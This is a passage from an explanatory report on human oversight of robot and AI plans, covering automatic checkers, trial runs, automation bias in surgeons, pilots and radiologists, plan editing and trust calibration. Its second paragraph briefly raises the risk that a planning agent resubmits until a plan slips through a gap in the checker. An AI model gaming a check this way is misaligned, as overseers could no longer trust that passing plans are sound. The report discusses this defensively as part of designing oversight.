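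*AstroAgentBench* (2026) gives AI agents based on language models seven kinds of space-mission planning task, and uses conventional programs to check whether each plan is feasible and score its value to the mission. The best agents came close to or beat the reference solvers on several kinds of task. Even strong agents did less well on tasks involving geometry or design, and weaker ones often failed to produce a valid plan of much value. In the most successful runs, the agents used the checker's feedback to correct their own calculations and kept plans that had already passed.

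This seems a better way to divide the work for a robot than asking one language model to approve another's plan. But an agent that can keep resubmitting may eventually find a plan that passes because of a gap in the checker. Engineers can reduce this risk by never giving the planner feedback from one of the tests. A language model could still suggest rules that people forgot, for an engineer to confirm and add to the checker.

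### Trial runs in a factory

Factory engineers usually start with an offline simulation built from drawings of the arm, the parts and the surroundings. It shows whether the arm can reach every position, whether a joint would turn too far and whether anything in the drawings is in the way. A technician then runs the program on the real arm at the reduced speed set by safety standards, often without a part at first. The technician holds an enabling switch, which typically has three positions and lets the arm move only in the middle one, so the arm stops if the technician lets go or clenches the switch in alarm. If the slow run goes well, everyone leaves the enclosure and the technician raises the speed in steps.

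Simulated friction can also be misleading here. Suppose a gripper holds a 2 kg metal part between two fingers, each pressing with 30 newtons (N). Friction can support up to 2 × μ × 30 N, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.4 in the simulation, friction can support 24 N, and the part weighs 19.6 N, so it doesn't slip. If the real part is oily and μ is only 0.3, friction can support just 18 N and the part slips. The technician will see this in the slow run if they use an oily part.

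A dry part may hold in the slow run but slip at a higher speed. When the arm swings round a corner of radius r at speed v, the part needs a sideways force of m·v²/r, where m is its mass. Suppose this force acts along the faces of the fingers, so that friction has to provide it. On a corner with a 100 mm radius, the force is 1.25 N at 250 mm per second and 20 N at 1 metre per second. At the higher speed, this force and the part's weight together put a load of √(19.6² + 20²), or 28 N, on the grip, which is more than the 24 N available. At three-quarters of that speed the load is 22.6 N, so the technician would see no slip until the last increase in speed.

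Contact between hard objects is at least as difficult to simulate. Many simulators let two objects overlap slightly, then push them apart as if there were a spring between them. Engineers may choose a soft spring to keep the calculation stable. If a peg meets a surface 0.2 mm earlier than planned and the real stiffness is 200 N per millimetre, the force is 40 N. With a simulated stiffness of 50 N per millimetre, the simulation would show a harmless 10 N.

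| Fault | Where it is likely to show first |
|---|---|
| A target is out of reach | Offline simulation |
| The arm hits a fixture that is in the drawings | Offline simulation |
| Someone has moved the fixture, or fitted a longer gripper | Slow run |
| A hose catches on the elbow | Slow run |
| An oily part slips | Slow run with a real part |
| A dry part slips on a fast corner | Full speed |
| The arm and the conveyor get out of step | Full speed |
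| One part in 500 is badly made | Production |

A few successful trial runs are weak evidence about rare faults. After 50 successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 6%, according to the 3/n rule also used for simulations.

Rover teams can't rehearse a drive on the actual site. JPL has a Mars Yard that reproduces Martian terrain, and it also takes prototypes into the desert. NASA JPL's *NASA Testing Advanced Capabilities for Moon, Mars Rovers* (2026) reports that engineers tested a rover called ERNEST in southern California in March 2026. They tested it at all hours because the long shadows at dawn and dusk resemble those near the Moon's poles. These tests can expose weaknesses in a rover's wheels or software, but they can't show whether a particular corridor on Mars has soft sand.

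## Approving, editing or rejecting the plan

After the displays, checks and tests, the operator still has to approve, edit or reject the plan. Operators can approve a plan with a clearly visible fault because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily.

### Surgeons and wrong incision lines

Morais, Godbole and colleagues tested 19 surgeons on 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals, according to *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), STITCHES's newsletter summary of their paper in *Surgical Endoscopy*. Overlays on the frames suggested where to cut. They were mock-ups, not real AI output, and some were wrong.

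The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays, or 60.6%. They accepted 76.9% of the correct ones, and 65.4% of all their decisions were right. These percentages fit a total of about 231 decisions, 160 of them on correct overlays, so about 31% of the overlays were wrong.

A surgeon who accepted every overlay would have been right 69% of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons who used their judgement, so the surgeons had trouble telling good overlays from bad ones. Their judgement could still be useful, because cutting in the wrong place is usually much worse than rejecting a good suggestion.

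### How much risk approval removes

Suppose an AI system is wrong much less often, in 5% of its suggestions, and surgeons accept wrong and correct ones at the same rates as in the experiment. Out of 1,000 suggestions, this would happen:

| | Suggestions | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Correct | 950 | 731 | 219 |
| All | 1,000 | 761 | 239 |

Of the 761 accepted suggestions, 30 are wrong, which is about 4%. Approval has reduced the error rate from 5% to 4%.

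The surgeons reject 239 suggestions, including 20 of the 50 wrong ones. If they had rejected 239 at random, they would have stopped about 12 wrong ones. For every wrong suggestion they stop, they turn down 11 good ones.

The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, meaning the number of wrong suggestions for each correct one:

odds after approval = odds before × (share of wrong ones accepted / share of correct ones accepted)

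For these surgeons, the last term is 0.606/0.769, or 0.79, so approval reduces the odds of an error by about a fifth, whatever the initial odds. A reviewer who accepted only 10% of wrong suggestions and 95% of correct ones would multiply the odds by 0.105, reducing a 5% error rate to about 0.6%.

In the earlier cost example, the check paid for itself if a faulty plan would cost at least about $7,500. Using the surgeons' rates and keeping the other figures the same raises that threshold to about $16,000. A wrong cut in surgery can easily cost more than that, so approval could still be worthwhile, but approval leaves most of the danger in place.

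### What still frames and a mock AI leave out

The 4% figure is an illustration, not an estimate for any real product. With only 71 wrong overlays, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 49% to 72%, and the range is probably wider because each surgeon made several of the decisions.

During an operation, a surgeon can also pull on the tissue, move the camera or ask a colleague, which isn't possible with a still frame. Real overlays also change from moment to moment. In *Do segmentation metrics reflect clinical reality?* (2025), surgeons who rated AI overlays of anatomy complained of instability, which a surgeon might be able to read as a sign that the software has low confidence. Novices tended to rate the overlays more leniently.

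The person using an AI system can affect how well it works. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe. A surgeon who moves the camera badly might similarly get worse suggestions, and testing the system on prepared frames would not reveal this.

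The researchers chose what the mock AI's errors looked like and how common they were. Real errors may be subtler, or may cluster in patients with unusual anatomy. The surgeons also had no patient in front of them, which could have made them less careful, and no past experience of good advice from the system, which could have made them more suspicious. It is hard to say in which direction these differences would change the result.

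An acceptance rate also can't show that the overlay caused a mistake. A surgeon who accepts a wrong incision line may have been about to cut there anyway. To isolate automation bias, researchers need to know what each person would have decided alone, then count how often people abandon a correct decision for a wrong suggestion. According to *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, clinicians in one study of a computerised diagnostic system did this in 6% of cases.

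### Pilots who missed what they didn't expect

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied approval before execution in aircraft. They asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control on, for example, altitude and route). Each descent contained a conflict. Either the goals in the clearance were incompatible, or the automation was going to carry out the clearance inappropriately.

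The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and so let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly bad at noticing problems in how the automation carried out the clearance, and were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected. This weakens the case for approving actions in advance, which some pilots say they prefer.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why extra actions are easy to miss. Pilots of highly automated aircraft now look only at particular instruments, to confirm that the aircraft is doing what they expect. In some aircraft, for example, the flight computer deletes all the altitude restrictions for the descent when the pilot selects a different runway. Pilots who don't expect this often don't look at the restrictions, so they don't notice the deletion.

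The same thing could easily happen with a robot. Suppose a technician asks for a plan to change the gripper, and the plan also resets the force limit to its factory setting. The technician checks that the robot puts down the old gripper, picks up the new one and locks it, then approves the plan without noticing the reset, because they weren't thinking to check the force limit.

People can miss an error even when they look in the right place. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

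Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reports that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to poor detection, so overtrust was not the only problem. Pilots who trusted the controllers may not have looked for contradictions in their instructions. The effect of distrusting the automation is harder to explain. Perhaps pilots who distrusted it used it less and so knew less about what it would do.

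### When people edit the plan

An operator who dislikes part of a plan may be able to change it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this helps, using a software agent instead of a robot. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. It wrote a plan for an everyday job, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment.

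The researchers recruited 347 people online to do six tasks each, and analysed the results of 248, excluding the rest mainly for failing attention checks. The 248 formed four groups of about 60. One group could edit the plan before the agent started, one could approve or change each action as the agent came to it, one could do both, and one could do neither. Three of the tasks came with a good plan and three with a flawed one, and the researchers rated the quality of every plan from 1 to 5.

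The table compares people who could do neither with people who could only edit the plan.

| Task | Quality, unedited | Quality, edited | Correct result, unedited | Correct result, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card bill (flawed plan) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
| Book a TV repair (flawed plan) | 3.0 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
| Set alarms (good plan) | 5.0 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
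| Book flights (good plan) | 5.0 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip (good plan) | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |

With all four groups included, editing significantly improved the currency plan but significantly worsened the TV repair plan and all three good plans. The results changed by a statistically significant amount in only two tasks, improving in the currency task and worsening in the alarm task.

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent performed only one action per step, so it always left one transaction out. Splitting the step in two would have fixed this, but about nine in ten people who could edit the plan still got the wrong result. A simple program could probably have found the fault, because it was in the plan's format.

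The good plans had nothing to fix, so any change that mattered was likely to make them worse. Participants deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times, and the deletions may have removed details that the agent needed. The researchers excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans, so the table may slightly understate the harm from editing.

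Before the agent started, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the correct outcome. In the two groups that couldn't edit, an average of 87% trusted the flawed plans, and the same percentage trusted the good ones. The last term of the odds formula is therefore 1, and approving plans based on this trust would have screened out faulty ones no better than chance.

He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan with the top rating or distrusted a plan with a lower one. All four groups scored about 50%, the same as someone would score by trusting every plan when three were good and three were flawed. Being able to edit plans made no difference to calibration overall but worsened it in the alarm task, probably because some people trusted plans that they had just spoiled.

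This measure is a bit harsh, because a flawed plan doesn't always fail. The flawed plan for the credit card bill led to a correct result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so trusting it was reasonable. The plan for the trip was right, but the agent usually chose an unsuitable itinerary while carrying it out, and only 6% of the results were correct. The figure rose to 23% among people who could step in at each action but not edit the plan, so most of them still missed the problem.

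People who could edit the plan also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Across the six tasks, the four groups got an average of between 47% and 56% of the results right, and the differences weren't significant.

A surgeon adjusting a row of stitches knows far more about the job than an online participant editing the steps of an unfamiliar program, so editing could well work better in surgery. But an edit could still spoil a sound plan. In the earlier example of the robot with two grippers, the order of two steps determined whether the plan was valid or impossible. An edited plan should therefore go through the automatic checks again. He and colleagues didn't test this, but rechecking takes little effort when the checker is a program.

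### Why people accept faulty plans

*Rare errors.* Even a perfectly rational operator would let through a larger share of faulty plans when faults are rare, because most odd-looking plans would turn out to be fine. Suppose an oddity, such as an unusually long path, appears ten times as often in faulty plans as in sound ones. A plan with this oddity is faulty about 82% of the time if 31% of all plans are faulty, as in the experiment with surgeons, but only about 9% of the time if 1% are. Real operators also get little practice when faults are rare, because they may go weeks without meeting one.

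Automation bias can appear even when errors are common. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the system credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
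|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The gap in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions includes any benefit from the correct ones as well as the harm from the wrong ones. The AI was simulated, as it was for the surgeons.

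*Anchoring on the first plan seen.* Anchoring means giving too much weight to an early piece of information. Researchers often measure the influence of advice with this formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, then changes the estimate to 50% after learning that an AI estimates 60%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely.

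In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts make such estimates for 20 images, first alone and then with an AI two weeks later. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's number counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases its wrong advice overturned a correct assessment. Some of those changes may have happened only because people don't always give the same answer twice.

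Giving equal weight to good, independent advice is sensible when the answer is a number, because averaging estimates such as 40% and 60% rarely causes serious harm. But many robot plans don't allow a compromise. A surgeon cuts either the correct duct or the wrong one, so a pull towards the robot's choice either has no effect or changes which duct the surgeon cuts.

*Time pressure.* The pilots missed more conflicts when they were rushed. In Rosbach's experiment, a time limit on half of the images didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it led experts to rely more on the AI, and the resulting errors were larger. Rosbach and colleagues note that people under time pressure relied on automation more in some other studies and less in others.

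According to Olson, the pilots' main difficulty was that they had no expectation of their own about what the plan should look like. This makes the other causes worse, because someone without an expectation has nothing to compare the plan with. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* adds that people tend to choose whichever path takes the least thought and to assume that the machine's analysis is better than theirs. Accepting the plan on the screen takes less thought than working out an alternative.

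### Forming a view first

The obvious remedy is to have operators decide what they want before they see the robot's plan. A surgeon could mark the intended cut on a clean image, and the software would then show its own line beside it. The surgeon could compare the two lines, and the software could highlight any differences.

A hypothetical robot chooses between two clamping points on a part and is right 95% of the time. A technician working alone is right 90% of the time, and the two make mistakes independently. In 1,000 jobs, the robot is wrong 50 times. The technician disagrees with it in 45 of those cases and makes the same mistake in the other five. The technician also disagrees 95 times when the robot is right. So 140 jobs need a second look, and these include 90% of the robot's errors.

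The technician is wrong in about two-thirds of the disagreements, so overruling the robot every time would introduce more errors than it corrects. Someone needs to measure the part or look at the drawing again. If the technician sees the robot's choice before making their own, the technician's mistakes are no longer independent of the robot's, and many of the useful disagreements will disappear.

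None of the experiments described here compared operators who formed a view first with operators who didn't, so the case for forming one rests mostly on the explanation of the pilots' failures. In Rosbach's study, everyone had made an independent estimate two weeks earlier. Their own estimates still counted slightly more than the AI's, but 7% of cases went wrong anyway, so an earlier view gives at best partial protection. More experienced experts, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI.

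Working out the whole plan also takes time, and an operator who has to do it gains little from a robot that plans. Asking the operator for only the one or two most important decisions, such as which tube to cut, seems a reasonable compromise.

An interface can at least avoid making things worse. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* recommends that surgeons be able to hide the overlay and see the plain video, and that the software avoid signals that resemble a green light to cut.

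### Comparing alternatives

A good alternative can expose weaknesses in a plan that looked fine by itself. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Leon and colleagues, described in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*. Surgeons judged the answers that five language models gave to 15 complex heart-surgery cases, then could revise their judgements after seeing experts' reference answers. They changed 7.57% of their ratings from approval to disapproval and only 2.59% in the other direction, which suggests they had mostly erred by approving too much.

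The experts' answers were independent of the AI's, and the surgeons had good reason to think they were better. Two plans from the same robot offer neither advantage, because both may depend on the same bad scan. The surgeons may also have deferred to the experts the way people defer to a machine. The result is fairly weak evidence for showing operators several robot plans, but better evidence for getting a second plan from another source when the stakes justify the extra effort.

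### Practising on seeded errors

If real faults are too rare to learn from, trainers can add some to practice cases. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine does this in *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan Review*, which offers radiotherapy plan reviewers mock patient charts with hidden errors. A physicist reviews five charts in the usual way and compares the findings with an answer key. For each missed error, the physicist considers whether anything else in the clinic would have caught it, then revises the review procedure.

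The programme's page gives no figures on whether physicists catch more errors afterwards. The method seems well suited to the problem because it gives people examples of particular faults and tells them which ones they missed. General teaching about AI may be less useful. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, describes a test of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to spot their errors. They still followed wrong suggestions that the researchers had planted in ChatGPT's advice. Since all 44 had taken the training, the test can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

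A workplace could also mix plans with seeded errors into its routine reviews, provided that the robot can't carry them out if somebody approves them. If 1% of plans are really faulty and seeding raises the total to 5%, the odd-looking plan from the earlier example is faulty about 34% of the time instead of 9%, which makes it much more worthwhile to investigate. Operators might also become too suspicious and reject more plans that are sound, so the workplace should count these rejections too. Measuring performance precisely takes many seeded errors. An operator who catches 12 out of 20 has a measured detection rate of 60%, but the true rate could be from about 39% to 78%.

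### Allowing time and recording reasons

The most direct evidence, though modest, supports giving people more time. The pilots found more conflicts when they weren't rushed. Rosbach's experts relied less on the AI when they had no time limit, but they let it overturn correct assessments just as often. More time may therefore make mistakes smaller but not less frequent. None of these studies tested a forced delay before the approve button works, and an operator could spend that delay looking at something else.

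Several authors recommend keeping a record of decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* suggests recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. A hospital could then count how often the AI's advice changed a correct decision to a wrong one, and how often it did the opposite. With 8 harmful changes and 20 helpful ones, for example, the advice would have done more good than harm, and the 8 cases would show where people need help.

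Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, want software to discourage people from accepting a machine's advice without thinking. They discuss "reflection machines", which prompt people to examine their reasons for a decision, and "defeaters", considerations that count against the machine's advice. Their argument is philosophical and concerns the operator's duty to exercise judgement as much as the number of errors. None of the sources that recommend records or prompts for reasons reports testing whether they improve approval decisions.

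The reviews of thyroid diagnosis and gallbladder surgery both advise documenting cases where a clinician disagrees with the AI. But if a surgeon has to write a paragraph to reject a plan and can accept it with one click, the paperwork becomes a reason to accept. Asking for a short reason either way would avoid this. To accept a plan, for example, the surgeon could name the landmark that shows the cut is in the right place.

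## How trust rises, falls and recovers

An operator who approves and rejects a robot's plans for months will form an opinion of the robot. One view is that having to check the plans undermines trust, because the requirement signals doubt, takes effort and removes much of the benefit of autonomy. The opposing view is that checking builds trust, because it gives the operator evidence about the robot and some control over it.

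Both views treat three questions as one: whether low trust makes people check more, whether checking changes how much they trust the robot, and whether it brings their trust closer to how well the robot performs. Suppose a surgeon distrusts a new suturing robot, studies every plan, and finds the plans better than expected on straight runs and worse at corners. Low trust caused the checking. The surgeon's average trust may end up where it started, but it now matches the robot's performance much better because it is higher for straight runs and lower for corners.

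### Does low trust make people check more?

In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) had people supervise a simulated pasteurising plant in which they could leave a function to the automation or do it by hand. The more they trusted the automation, the more they used it and the less they monitored it. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's output. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to other components.

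The link between trust and monitoring could run in either direction, because operators who watch the automation less also notice fewer of its faults.

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) measured the effect of changing the conditions between drives. Forty people used a driving simulator in which the car steered itself and they could watch videos on a tablet. In the second drive, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and participants believed that half their pay depended on their driving.

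| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of time looking at the tablet | 42% | 27% |

Checking rose as trust fell, which we would expect if low trust causes checking. But a driver might watch the road more closely in heavy rain no matter how much they trusted the car, so the experiment can't separate the effect of trust from the effect of risk.

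The stakes also affect whether distrust leads to action. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a person and a robot arm clear a table holding three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the arm reaches for something, the person can let it continue or pick up the object themselves. People let the robot take the bottles even when they didn't trust it much, because dropping one would do no harm. They usually stopped it from taking the glass unless their trust was high.

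People can also change how they rely on a robot without trusting it more or less. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai and colleagues (2013) found that feedback changed how people divided control between themselves and a robot, independently of how much they trusted it. So low trust probably causes some checking, but it isn't the only cause.

### Does checking change trust?

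The most direct test would be to randomly assign some operators to approve a robot's plans and others only to watch the results, then compare their trust. None of the experiments described here made this comparison, so the evidence is indirect.

Some of the evidence on how trust changes comes from 222 people who did the table-clearing task online and rated their trust after every object. When they let the robot continue, their trust rose if it succeeded and fell if it failed. When they took the object themselves, their trust stayed the same or dropped slightly.

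This supports part of the view that checking undermines trust, since an operator who keeps taking over gets little evidence about the robot. But an operator who checks 100 plans and approves 95 still sees those 95 carried out.

Trust can also change when people learn whether a plan was right. In the ball-carrying experiment, participants' trust changed when they learned that the search program's plans were correct.

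The best evidence about control comes from forecasting. People often refuse to use an algorithm once they learn that it makes mistakes, even if it is better than they are. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) paid participants for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm's forecasts when they could modify them, and they performed better as a result. This held even when they could make only very small changes, which suggests that they wanted some control but not necessarily a lot.

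Letting people change an algorithm's forecasts can reduce the overall error even if their changes make those forecasts worse, because more people may use the algorithm. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the algorithm is off by 10 points on average and people's own forecasts by 15. If 40% of people use the algorithm when they can't change its forecasts, the average error is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 15 = 13. If allowing changes raises the algorithm's error to 11 but leads 70% of people to use it, the average error is 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 15 = 12.2.

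The same reasoning applies to a robot only if people would otherwise refuse to use it. A surgeon who would have accepted the robot's good plan anyway gains nothing from being able to edit it and may make it worse, as people often did when they edited the software agent's plans. Dietvorst and colleagues also measured reliance (whether people chose the algorithm) rather than trust. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* cites a more direct link between control and trust, a finding by Sauer, Nickel and Wastell that trust increases when operators have authority over how a system functions.

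The claim that a required check signals doubt about the robot seems to be the least tested part of the argument. Researchers could test it by having all participants check the same plans, but telling half that the hospital requires approval for every robot and the other half that it requires approval because of concerns about this one. If the second group trusted the robot less, the signal would explain the difference, because both groups would have done the same work and seen the same evidence.

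### Surgeons' and workers' views

Surgeons have a reason to check a robot's plan even if they trust the robot, because they keep full legal and ethical responsibility for the result, however much technology helps them, as Cho and colleagues point out. Cho and colleagues also cite a finding by Shahid and colleagues (2025) that lack of transparency is the main barrier to adopting AI in spine and brain surgery. If so, giving surgeons more to inspect would make them more willing to use these systems. Cho and colleagues argue that good oversight can make it possible to use more capable robots safely, and shouldn't be seen only as a limit on autonomy.

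This evidence is about what holds back adoption, not how surgeons feel after approving many plans. Most airline pilots in the survey described earlier preferred to approve actions in advance, but they weren't asked whether doing so made them trust the automation more.

Outside the laboratory, researchers watched experienced railway signallers at four signalling centres for 90 minutes. The signallers worked quite differently even when conditions at their workstations were very similar, and how often they intervened was related to some aspects of their trust. This fits the laboratory finding that trust and behaviour are related, but an observational study can't establish which causes which. Comparable evidence about factory workers who approve robot plans is hard to find.

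### What a failure does to trust

If checking builds trust by supplying evidence, it matters which evidence people respond to. Hancock and colleagues pooled earlier experiments in a 2011 meta-analysis of trust in robots. As Rezaei Khavas and colleagues report, characteristics of the robot had the greatest effect, followed by the task and environment, and then by characteristics of the person. The robot's performance was especially important, according to *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*. (A newer meta-analysis, Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2023), *How and why humans trust*, is about trust between people, so it shouldn't be cited as an update of these results.)

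People react differently to different kinds of poor performance. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

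The table shows how the average score changed after the first video. Some participants saw only a failure, while others saw the robot fail and then succeed in the same video.

| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to open its gripper and pushed the bottle | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze on the way to the bottle | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
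| Put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Succeeded straight away | | +1.31 |

People's opinion of the robot fell most when it carried out a good plan badly, and least when it smoothly carried out a wrong one. Of the people who saw the robot throw away the thermos and leave the bottle on the table, 42% counted it as a success. The differences among the five failures narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for strong evidence after correction for multiple tests, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

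Checking a robot's plan before it acts can catch the wrong choice of object, but not a gripper that fails to open. If operators judge a robot by how it moves, they may see no need to check one that moves smoothly but plans poorly, even though it needs checking more than most.

### Early and late failures

Researchers have disagreed about whether a robot's failure damages trust more when it comes early or late. Desai and colleagues repeatedly asked people during a run whether their trust in a remote robot had gone up or down. When they added up the answers, trust was lower if the failure came early. An earlier experiment, which measured trust only at the end, found that late failures did more damage.

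Ebinger and colleagues suspect that both results come from how trust was measured. Suppose an operator rates trust eight times, starting at 6. A failure cuts the rating to 3, and it then rises by one point each time until it returns to 6. An early failure gives the ratings 6, 6, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, and a late one gives seven 6s followed by a 3.

| | Average of all eight ratings | Last rating |
|---|---|---|
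| Early failure | 5.25 | 6 |
| Late failure | 5.63 | 3 |

The early and late failures did equal damage to trust. The early failure lowers the average rating more because the average includes the slow recovery after it, whereas the run is too short to show the recovery from the late failure. The last rating is lower after the late failure because trust has had no time to recover.

Ebinger and colleagues compared trust ratings just before and just after a failure. In the third drive, the simulated car swerved into the next lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time, near the beginning or end of the drive depending on the group. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 20 people in each group, the true difference could be more than ten percentage points in either direction.

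Trust among people whose car had failed early was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve, and it kept rising over the next few ratings until it had fully recovered. Drivers looked at the road more after the failure and then went back to watching videos, with no sign that going back took longer than the initial increase in attention. If robot operators react similarly, their extra care after a failure may be short-lived.

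### Apologies and later successes

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair*, tested what happens when a robot apologises. Thirty university students worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks based on construction work. The robot fetched foam blocks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in a storage area in the other. For each task, the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face. The researchers then had it fail, show a sad face, apologise and ask for a second chance.

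Average trust was 65.3 out of 100 before the students had worked with the robot.

| | Fetching blocks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

After the apology, the students regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the fetching task (8.6 of 19.5 points) and 38% in the counting task. All the students received an apology, so some of this recovery might have happened without one as they got over the failure.

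In the fetching task, the apology raised ratings of the robot's friendliness and communication above their starting level, but ratings of its competence recovered only partly. This seems reasonable, since an apology gives no evidence that the robot will do better next time. Some of the students with the most negative attitudes to robots said that on a noisy, rushed building site, they would prefer immediate action to an apology.

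After one failure, 90% of the students were willing to give the robot another chance at a similar task, but only 63% were willing after two. The timing of an apology may also matter. Nayyar and Wagner (2018) found that attempts to repair trust worked better when the robot made them later rather than earlier.

A robot can also win back trust without apologising. After their first video, all of Violette's participants watched the robot succeed twice. Afterwards, 95% of them favoured the robot over the coin with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. The failure still had some effect, as people who had first seen only a failure averaged 3.88, compared with 4.58 for those who saw a success in every video.

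It is debatable whether people should recover their confidence this quickly on a record of only two successes and one failure. A common way to estimate the chance of another success from so little evidence is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 3 out of 5, or 60%. That is enough to prefer the robot to a coin toss, but not to let it cut bone unchecked.

### Does checking make trust better calibrated?

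People can still depend on a robot after seeing clear evidence that it is unreliable. In a 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues, a robot guided 26 people to a conference room, and half of them saw it navigate badly. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm, and all 26 people followed the robot. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), participants opened the door and saw the robot, brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway with exit signs they had come in through.

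The researchers had expected people to stop following a robot that had just proved unreliable. In Robinette and Wagner (2015), *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, a single failure had caused a significant loss of trust in a navigation task. People may have followed the robot anyway because the smoke and alarm left them little time to think, or because they assumed that a robot in an emergency must have been designed for it. Some may also have guessed that the emergency was staged, in which case following the robot would not show much trust. All of the people who had seen the robot perform badly followed it, but there were only about 13 of them, so as many as a fifth of people in general might not.

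The experiment shows that watching a robot fail doesn't guarantee caution. But participants had no chance to approve the robot's route beforehand, so it can't show whether a deliberate check would have helped. A display with a prompt to compare the robot's route with the exit signs might have led some of them to use the door they knew.

Checking can improve calibration by revealing faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. If 5 of a robot's 100 plans are faulty, and a third of faulty plans cause visible trouble when the robot carries them out, an operator who never checks will see about two failures and conclude that the robot is better than it is. An operator who checks and catches 40% of the faulty plans will reject two, and one of the remaining three will probably cause trouble. This operator then knows of three faults, which is closer to the true number.

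But suppose the operator also wrongly rejects 5% of the 95 sound plans, or about five, and never learns that they were sound. The operator will believe that about eight plans were faulty and will trust the robot too little. To calibrate their trust, operators need to find out what was wrong with the plans they rejected, if anything. A hospital could have a second person examine a sample of these plans, or run them in simulation.

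People also have to be able to do the check well. In Cho and colleagues' experiments on registration, people judged from images whether a robot's map of the spine or pelvis matched the patient. They could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough to verify a match reliably. A surgeon who approves a hundred such matches may feel that the robot has passed a hundred tests, even though many of those approvals are weak evidence that the match was right.

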